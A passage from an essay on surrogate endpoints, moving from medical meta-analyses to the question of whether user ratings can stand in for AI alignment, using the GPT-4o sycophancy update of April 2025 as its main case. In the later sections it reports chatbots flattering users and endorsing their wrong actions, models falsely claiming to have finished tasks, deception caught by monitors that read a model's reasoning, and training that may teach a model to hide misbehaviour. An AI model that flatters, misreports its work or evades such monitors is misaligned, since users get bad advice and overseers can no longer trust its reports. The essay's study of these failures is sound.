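The result also seems to conflict with analyses of single trials, in which CD4 counts probably explained no more than about 30% of zidovudine's benefit. Daniels and Hughes point out that both can be true. Suppose one drug adds 10 cells and prevents 3 deaths through the CD4 count and 7 by other routes, while a stronger drug doubles all three numbers. The CD4 count explains only 30% of either drug's benefit, but it predicts the total for both, at one death prevented per cell added. The prediction fails for a drug with a different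 ratio. Measurement error can also make a surrogate seem to explain too little within a trial, but it matters less in an average of hundreds of patients.

To check the line, Daniels and Hughes left out each comparison in turn and predicted its result from the others. All 24 results were within two standard deviations of the prediction, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the predictions were imprecise. Only one of the 24 predicted ranges excluded the possibility of no effect.

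### Trial-level and individual-level R²

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed the measures that are now standard. In its simpler form, trial-level R² is the squared correlation between the treatment effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome:

trial-level R² = (covariance of the two effects)² ÷ (variance of the effects on the surrogate × variance of the effects on the outcome)

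Trial-level R² is 1 if the points lie exactly on a sloping line, and 0 if the effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict the effect on the outcome. Individual-level R² is the squared correlation between patients' surrogate and outcome values, after removing differences due to the treatment and the trial.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Four drugs are each tested in a separate trial, large enough that we can ignore chance. In every control group, half the patients have a good marker reading. Of those, 80% survive, compared with 40% of the others, so 60% survive overall.

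| Drug | Patients with a good marker | Survival, good marker | Survival, poor marker | Survival overall | Effect on marker | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 50% | 65% | +10 | +5 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 20% | 55% | +20 | −5 |
| C | 80% | 60% | 35% | 55% | +30 | −5 |
| D | 90% | 70% | 20% | 65% | +40 | +5 |

In every group of every trial, patients with a good marker are much more likely to survive. All four drugs improve the marker. But the trial-level R² is exactly zero, so someone who knew only that a fifth drug raised the marker by 25 points could not predict whether it saved lives.

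Buyse and colleagues applied their method to four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true outcome was survival. Four trials are too few to fit a line, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a small trial of its own. That gave 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. Trial-level R² was 0.94 and individual-level R² was 0.89. They concluded that time to progression can replace survival as the outcome in this disease. For the same patients, the proportion of the treatment effect explained was 146%.

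Chance could explain much of the 0.94. In a hospital with ten patients, the difference between the groups is mostly chance. Progression and death were so closely linked in individual women that the same chance differences would appear in the estimated effects on both. The points could therefore produce an R² of nearly 0.9 even if the treatment worked equally well everywhere. A version of the model designed to separate chance from real differences gave 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.098, so the true value could easily be below 0.8.

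Their other example was a trial of interferon for macular degeneration, which gradually destroys eyesight. They tested whether the change in vision after six months could stand in for the change after a year. Across 36 centres, trial-level R² was 0.69 and individual-level R² was 0.48, and they judged both too low. The surrogate failed even though it was an earlier measurement of the same outcome.

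### The surrogate threshold effect

Trial-level R² doesn't show how much a new drug must improve the surrogate before anyone can expect a benefit. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* describes two more objections, from Gail and colleagues. An R² of 1 is impossible in practice, and it's unclear what lower value is good enough. Also, unless R² is 1, predicting the drug's effect on the true outcome from the surrogate involves an error that researchers can't remove by making the new trial bigger. If they measure the true outcome instead, a bigger trial can make the error as small as they like.

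Burzykowski and Buyse responded with the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that reliably predicts a benefit on the true outcome. To find it, researchers draw the regression line and a band around it that should contain 95% of new treatments' effects. When the effect on the surrogate is small, the band includes zero benefit. The threshold is the point at which the effect on the surrogate becomes large enough for the band to exclude zero.

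Daniels and Hughes published the necessary predictions for CD4 counts before the term existed. The table converts their predictions to hazard ratios, where a value below 1 means a lower risk of AIDS or death. A small trial would have a standard error of about 15 cells.

| Gain in CD4 count | Predicted hazard ratio | 95% range if the gain is known exactly | 95% range if its standard error is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
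| 10 cells | 0.91 | 0.76 to 1.09 | 0.66 to 1.26 |
| 20 cells | 0.84 | 0.70 to 1.01 | 0.60 to 1.15 |
| 30 cells | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.54 to 1.05 |
| 40 cells | 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.88 | 0.49 to 0.97 |

The threshold is a little over 20 cells if the gain is known exactly, and between 30 and 40 in a small trial. Of the 24 comparisons, 8 showed a gain of at least 30 cells, and 5 of those were against a placebo. CD4 counts could therefore show that a new drug was much better than nothing, but seldom that it was better than an existing one.

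Daniels and Hughes warn that a drug that passes the threshold might still have minimal benefit. They suggest requiring a gain of 30 or 40 cells for preliminary approval, and accepting less when a company is only deciding which drugs to study further.

A threshold is useful because doctors and companies can compare it with what drugs achieve. But *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* notes that many surrogates lack a threshold, and researchers sometimes borrow one. Manyara and colleagues describe a heart failure trial that aimed for a 40-metre improvement in how far patients could walk in six minutes, a threshold taken from trials in pulmonary arterial hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs).

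### Surrogates that have done well

DeMets and colleagues consider blood pressure a valid surrogate in trials of drugs that lower it, and the pooled analysis of 123 trials supports this. Some of these drugs make the body shed salt and water, while others relax the blood vessels or slow the heart. When such different drugs all help patients more as they lower pressure further, the benefit probably comes from the lower pressure and not from some other effect of a particular drug.

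LDL cholesterol also has a direct causal role, because it builds up in artery walls. But the early cholesterol treatments cut coronary deaths as predicted without cutting total deaths, so researchers have to validate a surrogate for a particular outcome. Ciani and colleagues give LDL cholesterol and blood pressure as examples of validated markers. They also include tumour response, which suggests that people use "validated" quite loosely.

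Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has largely displaced the CD4 count as the main surrogate for HIV drugs. It is closer to the cause of the disease, since the virus does the damage and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. The CD4 count is a later consequence, and a drug such as interleukin-2 can raise it without suppressing the virus. *The Meta analytic Framework for the Evaluation* attributes the switch from counting deaths and illnesses to using these markers partly to pressure to evaluate HIV drugs faster. By 2000, according to Buyse and colleagues, CD4 counts and viral load had replaced clinical outcomes in some AIDS trials. Once that happens, researchers have less data on deaths and illnesses with which to check the surrogate for later drugs.

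### Progression-free survival

Progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, is one of the most common surrogates in cancer trials, and its validity varies widely. The table compares it with other cancer surrogates. The checkpoint inhibitor figures are the squares of the correlations DeMets and colleagues report, and the breast cancer figure comes from the 12 trials of drugs given before surgery.

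| Surrogate | True outcome | Disease and treatment | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to progression | Survival | Ovarian cancer, two chemotherapy combinations | 0.94 |
| Tumour shrinkage | Survival | Solid tumours, checkpoint inhibitors | 0.32 |
| Progression-free survival | Survival | Solid tumours, checkpoint inhibitors | 0.18 |
| Pathological complete response | Relapse, progression or death | Early breast cancer, various drugs | 0.03 |

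Differences in what happens after progression explain part of the variation. In the ovarian cancer trials, most patients died within a year of progression, so a drug that delayed progression had little time to have other effects before death. But Buyse and colleagues note that this also meant the surrogate saved only a modest amount of time. A surrogate that occurs years before the true outcome saves more time but tends to be less reliable, because other things have longer to affect survival.

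One of those things is the next treatment. *Bedside implications of the use of surrogate endpoints* (Olivier, Haslam and colleagues, 2024) discusses a trial of osimertinib, taken after surgery for a type of lung cancer. The drug delayed relapse and raised five-year survival by 10 percentage points. However, 37% of the control patients relapsed and never received osimertinib, partly because the trial included countries with little access to it. If they had received it at relapse, the survival gain might have been smaller, even if the drug had delayed relapse just as much.

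Doctors detect progression on scans, so the recorded date can be weeks after the cancer started growing. Patients who leave a trial because of side effects can also distort the comparison between treatments, especially if one is more toxic.

Olivier and colleagues also follow pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug that won early approval based on pathological complete responses. In the trial that supported the approval, 46% of patients on pertuzumab had a complete response, compared with 29% of controls. In a later trial of patients treated after surgery, 94.1% of those on pertuzumab were alive without invasive disease after three years, compared with 93.2% on placebo. Heart problems occurred in 0.7% of patients on pertuzumab and 0.3% on placebo. Overall survival hadn't improved by the third interim analysis.

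A 17-point gain on the surrogate therefore went with a 0.9-point gain on a later outcome. The comparison is a little unfair because only 6.8% of the controls had relapsed or died, so a 17-point gain on the later outcome was impossible. Pertuzumab cut those events by about an eighth, and the absolute gain had grown to 2.7 points after eight years. Still, the size of the gain in complete responses was almost no guide to the later benefit patients could expect.

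### Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma

Patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, now live so long that trials take years to measure even progression-free survival. Researchers therefore want to use minimal residual disease, the small number of cancer cells that remain after treatment, as a surrogate endpoint. Most trials count a patient as clear if tests find fewer than one cancer cell in 100,000.

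In April 2024 an FDA advisory committee considered two meta-analyses of this marker, one from the University of Miami and one from an international team called i2TEAMM. The FDA accepts the marker for accelerated approval, which requires less proof than full approval. Ge and colleagues later did a similar analysis of 11 trials, reconstructing patients' results from published survival curves. They could use only trials that had published these curves, so their analysis doesn't repeat the committee's evidence.

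The patient-level evidence is strong. Patients with no detectable cancer cells progressed or died at about 29% of the rate of patients with detectable cells (confidence interval 24% to 36%), and the link appeared in all 11 trials.

The trial-level evidence is much less certain. Ge and colleagues estimated an R² of 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.89. An alternative formula for the same data gave 0.998. The drugs had similar effects in most of the trials, so the data give little idea of the regression line's slope. The outcome in this analysis was progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate, so even if minimal residual disease predicts progression perfectly, it may not predict overall survival.

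On this evidence, minimal residual disease is a better surrogate than pathological complete response. The lower end of its confidence interval is slightly above 0.25, the upper end of the interval for complete response in breast cancer. But the data aren't enough to determine whether minimal residual disease is a fairly poor surrogate or a very good one.

### Cut-offs and the number of trials

Ge and colleagues say that no official guidance sets the R² a surrogate needs, so researchers choose reasonable but arbitrary criteria. For full validation, i2TEAMM required at least one of two R² estimates to be above 0.8, neither to be below 0.7, and the lower confidence limit to be above 0.6. It also required a strong link between patients' results on the marker and their outcomes, with an odds ratio above 3.

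Accelerated approval requires only a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. Under the i2TEAMM criteria, a marker can meet this standard on its odds ratio alone. The marker in the 11 myeloma trials does so, with an odds ratio of 4.4, although it fails the trial-level requirement. This rule is hard to justify because the odds ratio measures only individual-level validity.

Ge and colleagues tested the criteria on simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials, for which they knew the right answer. The table shows how often a surrogate achieved each status. The ranges cover different strengths of the link between patients' markers and outcomes.

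| True trial-level R² | Full validation | "Reasonably likely" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3–6% | 99–100% |
| 0.65 | 23–26% | 97–100% |
| 0.95 | 49–75% | 97–100% |

The lower standard accepted 99% of surrogates with a trial-level R² of 0.30 and no link between patients' markers and outcomes, because the method greatly overestimates the odds ratio. In simulations designed to resemble the myeloma trials, the true odds ratio was 4 and the average estimate was 13. Ge and colleagues suggest that this is partly because patients who live longer have more chance to be counted as responders. Full validation worked better, but it still accepted about a quarter of the mediocre surrogates and rejected at least a quarter of the excellent ones.

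No fixed number of trials makes such an analysis reliable. Buyse and colleagues simulated small trials whose treatment effects varied little. Their software could fit the full model in 44% of attempts with 10 trials, 83% with 20 and 98% with 50. When the effects varied more, it succeeded in 82% of attempts with 10 trials. *Metrics to find a surrogate endpoint of OS in metastatic oncology trials* (2021) found that R² varied more in simulations with 5 trials than with 15. The real examples suggest that about a dozen trials can expose a very poor surrogate, as with complete response in breast cancer, but can't confirm a good one.

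Adding trials doesn't always make the estimate of a surrogate's strength more accurate. In Ge and colleagues' simulations, going from 10 trials to 30 cut the average overestimate of R² from 0.13 to 0.07 when the true value was 0.30. When the true value was 0.95, the average underestimate grew from 0.19 to 0.26. They conclude that adding trials improves the estimates, but these figures suggest that the method also tends to underestimate strong surrogates.

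Many decisions don't involve this kind of analysis. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2024) looked at how NICE, the body that advises on which treatments England's health service should pay for, appraised a selection of cancer drugs. The appraisals relied on 37 surrogates and gave a measure of association for only 6. One was a trial-level R² of 0.777, just below the 0.8 that i2TEAMM required. In some cases the only support was clinical opinion.

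### New drugs and new patients

A meta-analysis covers only the treatments and patients in its trials. All four ovarian cancer trials compared the same two drug combinations, one with doxorubicin and one without. The R² of 0.94 is therefore evidence, at most, that the relationship holds from one hospital to another, not that it holds for other drugs.

Daniels and Hughes included a wider range of treatments, but 13 of their 15 trials tested only drugs from one class, the nucleoside analogues. The largest prediction error in their check involved nevirapine, one of the two newer types of drug. Adding it to two older drugs raised CD4 counts by about 26 cells. The hazard ratio predicted from the other trials was 0.79, but the observed ratio was 1.23. The trial was small, so chance could explain the difference, but a surrogate tested mostly on older drugs is most likely to mislead when it is applied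 to a new type.

A drug that works in a new way may cause a harm that none of the earlier drugs caused. The prediction band doesn't account for such a harm, because its width depends on how much the earlier drugs differed from one another. Suppose 20 trials of similar drugs consistently show that a 30-point improvement in a marker cuts deaths by 15%, a relative risk of 0.85. If a new drug achieves the same improvement but has a side effect that raises deaths overall, the band around 0.85 may be too narrow to include that result. Adding more trials of the old drugs would make the band even narrower.

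Researchers can also reject a good drug this way. Checkpoint inhibitors act on the immune system and chemotherapy acts on the tumour, so DeMets and colleagues argue that evidence from chemotherapy trials for progression-free survival as a surrogate doesn't carry over to checkpoint inhibitors. They also advise caution when applying a surrogate from adults to children. Li and Wei (2026) point out in *SurroPilot* that, even within one disease, a marker can predict benefit well in one group of patients and badly in another.

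*A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) offers a partial solution: a model in which each drug class has its own relationship between the surrogate and the outcome, and classes with few trials borrow information from the others. This helps when a class has some trials that measured the true outcome. Predictions for an entirely new class depend on the assumption that it resembles the existing ones.

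Buyse and colleagues call this assumption a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology, but they think consistent results across different patients and treatments should increase confidence in a surrogate. On that basis, blood pressure is a safer surrogate for judging a new drug than time to progression in ovarian cancer, regardless of their R² values, because the evidence for blood pressure comes from drugs that work in several different ways.

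## User ratings as a surrogate for alignment

To judge user ratings by the same methods, a developer first has to decide what corresponds to the drug, the placebo group and the deaths. The table compares CAST with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

| | CAST | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Encainide or flecainide | The updated model |
| Control group | Patients on a placebo | Users of the previous version |
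| Surrogate | Extra heartbeats | Thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use |
| True outcome | Survival | Whether the model is aligned and good for its users |
| Who approves the treatment | The FDA | OpenAI |

A model update is more like a combination of drugs than a single drug. OpenAI often tests many training adjustments separately, then combines them in one model. The main changes in the April update had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks together they may have made the model sycophantic. Separate trials of two drugs can't rule out harm from taking them together.

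When a chatbot update is tested, the control group uses the previous version, with whatever faults it had, rather than a placebo. If each of ten updates makes the chatbot slightly more flattering, every test compares the new version with one that is nearly as flattering, and no test measures the total change.

No single measurement corresponds to survival. A developer could measure several things, and each leaves something out.

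### Candidates for the true outcome

Accuracy is the easiest to measure. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o, an AI grader with web access checked replies to typical ChatGPT prompts for factual errors. GPT-5's standard version had a 26% lower error rate among factual claims than GPT-4o, and 44% fewer replies with a major error. But on a set of short factual questions without web access, the share of wrong answers fell only from 52% to 47%, so the size of the improvement depends on the questions.

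People who checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. This weakens the case for using ratings as a guide to accuracy, because ordinary users probably check less carefully than people assigned to look for mistakes.

Accuracy scores don't cover advice that contains no fact to check. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives an example from a study led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky. Someone asked whether they had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o answered no, called their intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate. The top-voted human reply explained that a lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o gave bad advice, even though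 a fact-checker would find little to correct in it.

Users' later decisions and wellbeing are closer to what matters. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, since lonely people may use it more. But it's a bad sign for patterns of use as a surrogate, because even at the individual level, heavier use went with worse outcomes.

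ChatGPT has enough users for a developer to detect even some rare harms. In 2025 OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised this to 0.10%, an A/B test would need about 150,000 users per group to detect the change, by the usual rule of thumb. Together the two groups would be less than 0.04% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. The test would work only if somebody looked for the signs, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for distress when it released the April update.

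Wellbeing is slow to measure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out that in mental health a reply's effects unfold over months and years, and that the same reply may help one user and harm another. A user's wellbeing also doesn't capture effects on other people. A chatbot that helps a user cheat a business partner harms the partner but may leave the user better off.

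Developers can avoid the wait by asking experts to judge the replies, but experts don't always agree. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* describes a study in which three psychiatrists assessed 360 AI replies and often disagreed. If experts disagree because they have different views of what a good reply is, more careful rating won't resolve the disagreement.

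OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations. For each one, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good reply and a third reviewed them. OpenAI also asked 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support what they thought of the less serious conversations, and concluded that their views complement clinical guidance but can't replace it. That is a reasonable conclusion, though OpenAI designed the test, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the results.

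An average score can also hide failures in the conversations that matter most. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and identified 332 about mental health. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of these, suicidal crisis for 4.5% and psychosis for 0.9%, or about three conversations. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations without visibly changing its average. Even a high score is a surrogate until someone shows that people who use high-scoring models fare better.

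The remaining candidate is audited conduct, meaning what a system does when the user can't see or check it. For the GPT-5 report, OpenAI gave models tasks they couldn't complete, such as coding jobs that needed unavailable network access, and counted how often their replies misrepresented what they had done. An earlier model, o3, did this in 47% of the coding tasks, compared with 17% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

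OpenAI also monitored the reasoning that these two models write out before replying, in a large sample resembling real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a validation set, 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of all deceptive replies. If deception is rarer in real use than in that set, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

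An audit covers only the misconduct someone thought to look for. This audit also needs a model with readable reasoning, which GPT-4o didn't have. A model that is honest about its own actions can still give terrible advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI says it wanted the update to help the model make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. Among other changes to training, it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had trained on the votes in this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

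OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 6 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.9. If its weight rises to 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.5 to 7.0, and training will reinforce flattery even though the scores on each signal are the same as before.

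Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs votes and that this model was too easy to exploit. He argues that reinforcement learning, given several rewards, always optimizes the simplest. "Always" is too strong, but flattering a user is probably easier than solving their problem. Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the request also judges the reply, as happens with thumbs votes.

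Before release, OpenAI put the candidates through its usual checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers made many versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Results were also generally good on tests of behaviour that used fixed questions. But the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, but none of them tracked sycophancy.

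One version, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

Accounts differ about why OpenAI's in-house testers were uneasy. According to OpenAI, some thought the model felt slightly off and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account implies that the company failed to recognise the problem, whereas the employees' account implies that some staff recognised it and the company released the model anyway. OpenAI says it was wrong to launch the model on the strength of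 users' approval.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users quickly complained about absurd flattery. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

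The previous version, GG, dated from late March. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. If users of GG were the control group in the April test, as the dates suggest, the test compared one sycophantic model with another.

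Lambert wrote at the time that, for the people who train models' behaviour at AI companies, increasing user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That may be true, but by April 2025 how often users returned had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team, and the version it released was the one people returned to most. A company can therefore select for retention even if nobody trains a model to increase it.

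#### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score in training GPT-5, released in August 2025. On a fixed set of test messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour. It also warns that OpenAI built its new mental health tests around cases its models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

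Some outside evidence supports the claim that the newer models are safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists in which GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, cites two other outside studies that found improvements in later models. It also reports OpenAI's finding that, in long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed the safety policies in about 99% of replies, up from 86%. At 99%, a conversation with 100 replies would contain one failure on average.

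Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Some users thus disliked a better version, after users had preferred a worse one in April. These are only two cases, and the evidence of dislike in the second is mostly complaints and one manager's opinion, but neither supports treating a rise in approval as a rise in alignment.

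### How flattery raises ratings

In most of the medical failures, the drug changed the marker by a route that didn't help the patient. Flattery is such a route for ratings, because a reply can earn a thumbs-up for being pleasant to read even if it didn't help. Patterns of use have the same problem. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when people return, it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", but people also return to things they depend on.

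A thumbs-up is a user's response to a reply, not a step on the causal path to the user's wellbeing. Flattery can raise approval without improving the quality of the reply, distorting ratings much as finasteride could distort PSA readings. The table gives an invented example in which users vote on every reply.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful replies per 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Helpful replies that get a thumbs-up | 80% | 90% |
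| Unhelpful replies that get a thumbs-up | 40% | 70% |
| All replies that get a thumbs-up | 68% | 82% |
| Thumbs-down replies that were unhelpful | 56% | 67% |

The new version is less helpful but gets many more thumbs-ups. A thumbs-down still usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI says, and it has become a more reliable sign of a bad reply. A developer who checked individual replies would therefore trust the ratings more just as they became misleading about the update. A change in how easily users approve is enough to cause this surrogate paradox.

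User ratings cannot reflect conduct that users never see. If a model writes code with a security hole that nobody notices, the user will rate it the same as if the code were safe. Adding more users to an A/B test would not fix this.

Hidden misconduct can raise ratings. A user who can't check a coding job will probably prefer a false report that the work is finished to an admission that it isn't. The GPT-5 report acknowledges that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because success earns a high reward. Users who cast thumbs votes are also graders, and they are often in a poor position to check the work.

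A useful reply can also lower ratings. Telling someone that their business plan will fail may save them a lot of money but get a thumbs-down. A developer who relied on ratings would reject an update that helps users, just as relying on the surrogate would have meant rejecting interferon gamma in the trial of children with immune disorders, even though it helped them. When a reply concerns a quarrel, it may also affect the other person, who doesn't get to rate it.

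### Where ratings are safer than a medical surrogate

OpenAI can withdraw a model in days. HH lasted about three and a half days, by Lambert's count, whereas encainide and flecainide were on sale for years. Fast withdrawal limits how long each person is exposed, which is an advantage models have over drugs that harm people gradually.

But an update also reaches far more people than a drug does. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, gives the number of weekly users as 500 million. If all of them had used HH for the full three and a half days, their use would have totaled 1.75 billion person-days, or about 24 years of use by the 200,000 people taking the two heart drugs. The real exposure was lower, and a day of flattery is far less dangerous than a day on encainide, but withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people did on its advice.

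Rollback is also weak protection against an update that is only slightly bad, because somebody has to notice the fault first. OpenAI withdrew HH quickly because its flattery was ridiculous. GG's flattery was less blatant, and OpenAI kept that version after April with a changed system prompt. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

Popularity can make a model harder to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 but reversed the decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

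The other advantage of user ratings is that approval is partly an outcome in itself. Nobody wanted fewer extra heartbeats for their own sake, so once CAST showed that the drugs killed people, there was no reason left to give them to patients like those it studied. People who asked for GPT-4o back said they preferred its warmth and needed time to move creative work to another model. A developer who ignored them would be overriding adults' judgement about a product they use every day. An update that raises ratings has therefore probably done at least some good, unless it has misled people.

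This argument is strongest for considered judgements, such as what people say about a model after a month. It is weaker for a vote cast seconds after reading a compliment, and weakest for how often people return, which could reflect dependence. Users in the A/B test liked HH, but many of the most vocal users hated it after release. Even if approval is an outcome, OpenAI would still have to decide whose approval counts and when to ask for it.

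Ratings also have an advantage over medical markers. A developer can run the same request through the old and new versions of a model and have the same user rate both replies, whereas researchers running a drug trial can't see a patient's marker both with and without the drug. This comparison shows which requests get a more flattering reply from the new version, and which users prefer it. It can't show how the same person would have fared over six months with each version, so it helps much more with understanding the surrogate than with measuring the true outcome.

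### Where ratings are riskier

Alignment has no outcome measure as hard to dispute as deaths. The deaths in CAST ended the argument over encainide and flecainide, but when a developer's user ratings and accuracy scores disagree, the developer can always argue that accuracy is the wrong outcome or that another expert would have judged the replies differently.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Digital Trends reports the Wall Street Journal's count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long conversations in 2025. It notes that some cases involved other models and that these links don't show that the chatbot caused each incident. The cases are good reason to investigate, but we can't estimate a treatment effect from them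 without a comparison group.

The lack of an agreed outcome makes it harder to validate ratings as a surrogate for alignment than to reject them. Validation would require an outcome that covers everything alignment includes, so developers may never manage it. They can reject ratings on fairly modest evidence, by finding updates that raise ratings and clearly worsen something everyone cares about, such as the rate of psychotic episodes or of false claims about completed work. Experts who disagree about the best reply to an anxious user would mostly agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a delusion.

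The more serious difference is that training on ratings changes the model, while measuring a drug's effects doesn't change the drug. A link between ratings and helpfulness that held for earlier models can therefore weaken in the next one, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Blood pressure has kept its link to strokes across many drugs partly because arteries don't adapt to produce better readings.

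A sycophancy score adopted to correct for flaws in user ratings can also fail as a surrogate. OpenAI trained GPT-5 against such a score and then reported lower sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical review of the model's release, calls more subtle sycophancy "a large improvement" in the short term, but warns that training against one particular misbehaviour may teach models to hide it better. On that view, subtle flattery is more dangerous than obvious flattery because users don't notice it.

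The evidence so far suggests the improvement is real, since outside researchers who didn't use OpenAI's score also found the later models safer. But most such tests look for recognisable failures, such as agreeing with a delusion, so they would be less likely to catch subtler flattery. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some measurements out of training, though people who see the results may still choose models that do well on them.

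Companies also respond to measurement. In October 2025, six months after the GPT-4o update, Turley's message to employees linked to a list of goals for ChatGPT, one of which was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

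## Studies that measured both user approval and outcomes

When OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update, it measured whether users liked the model but not how they fared afterwards. Several studies have measured both approval and some kind of outcome, so we can check whether the two are correlated. None used an outcome as hard to dispute as the deaths in CAST.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested how often 11 widely used models endorse what a user has done. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The example of the rubbish in the park comes from this paper.

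They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum, in which readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Each read either a flattering reply that endorsed the person's behaviour or a critical one that agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows the effect of flattery, compared with criticism, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

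| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In every experiment, flattery raised approval and reduced participants' willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

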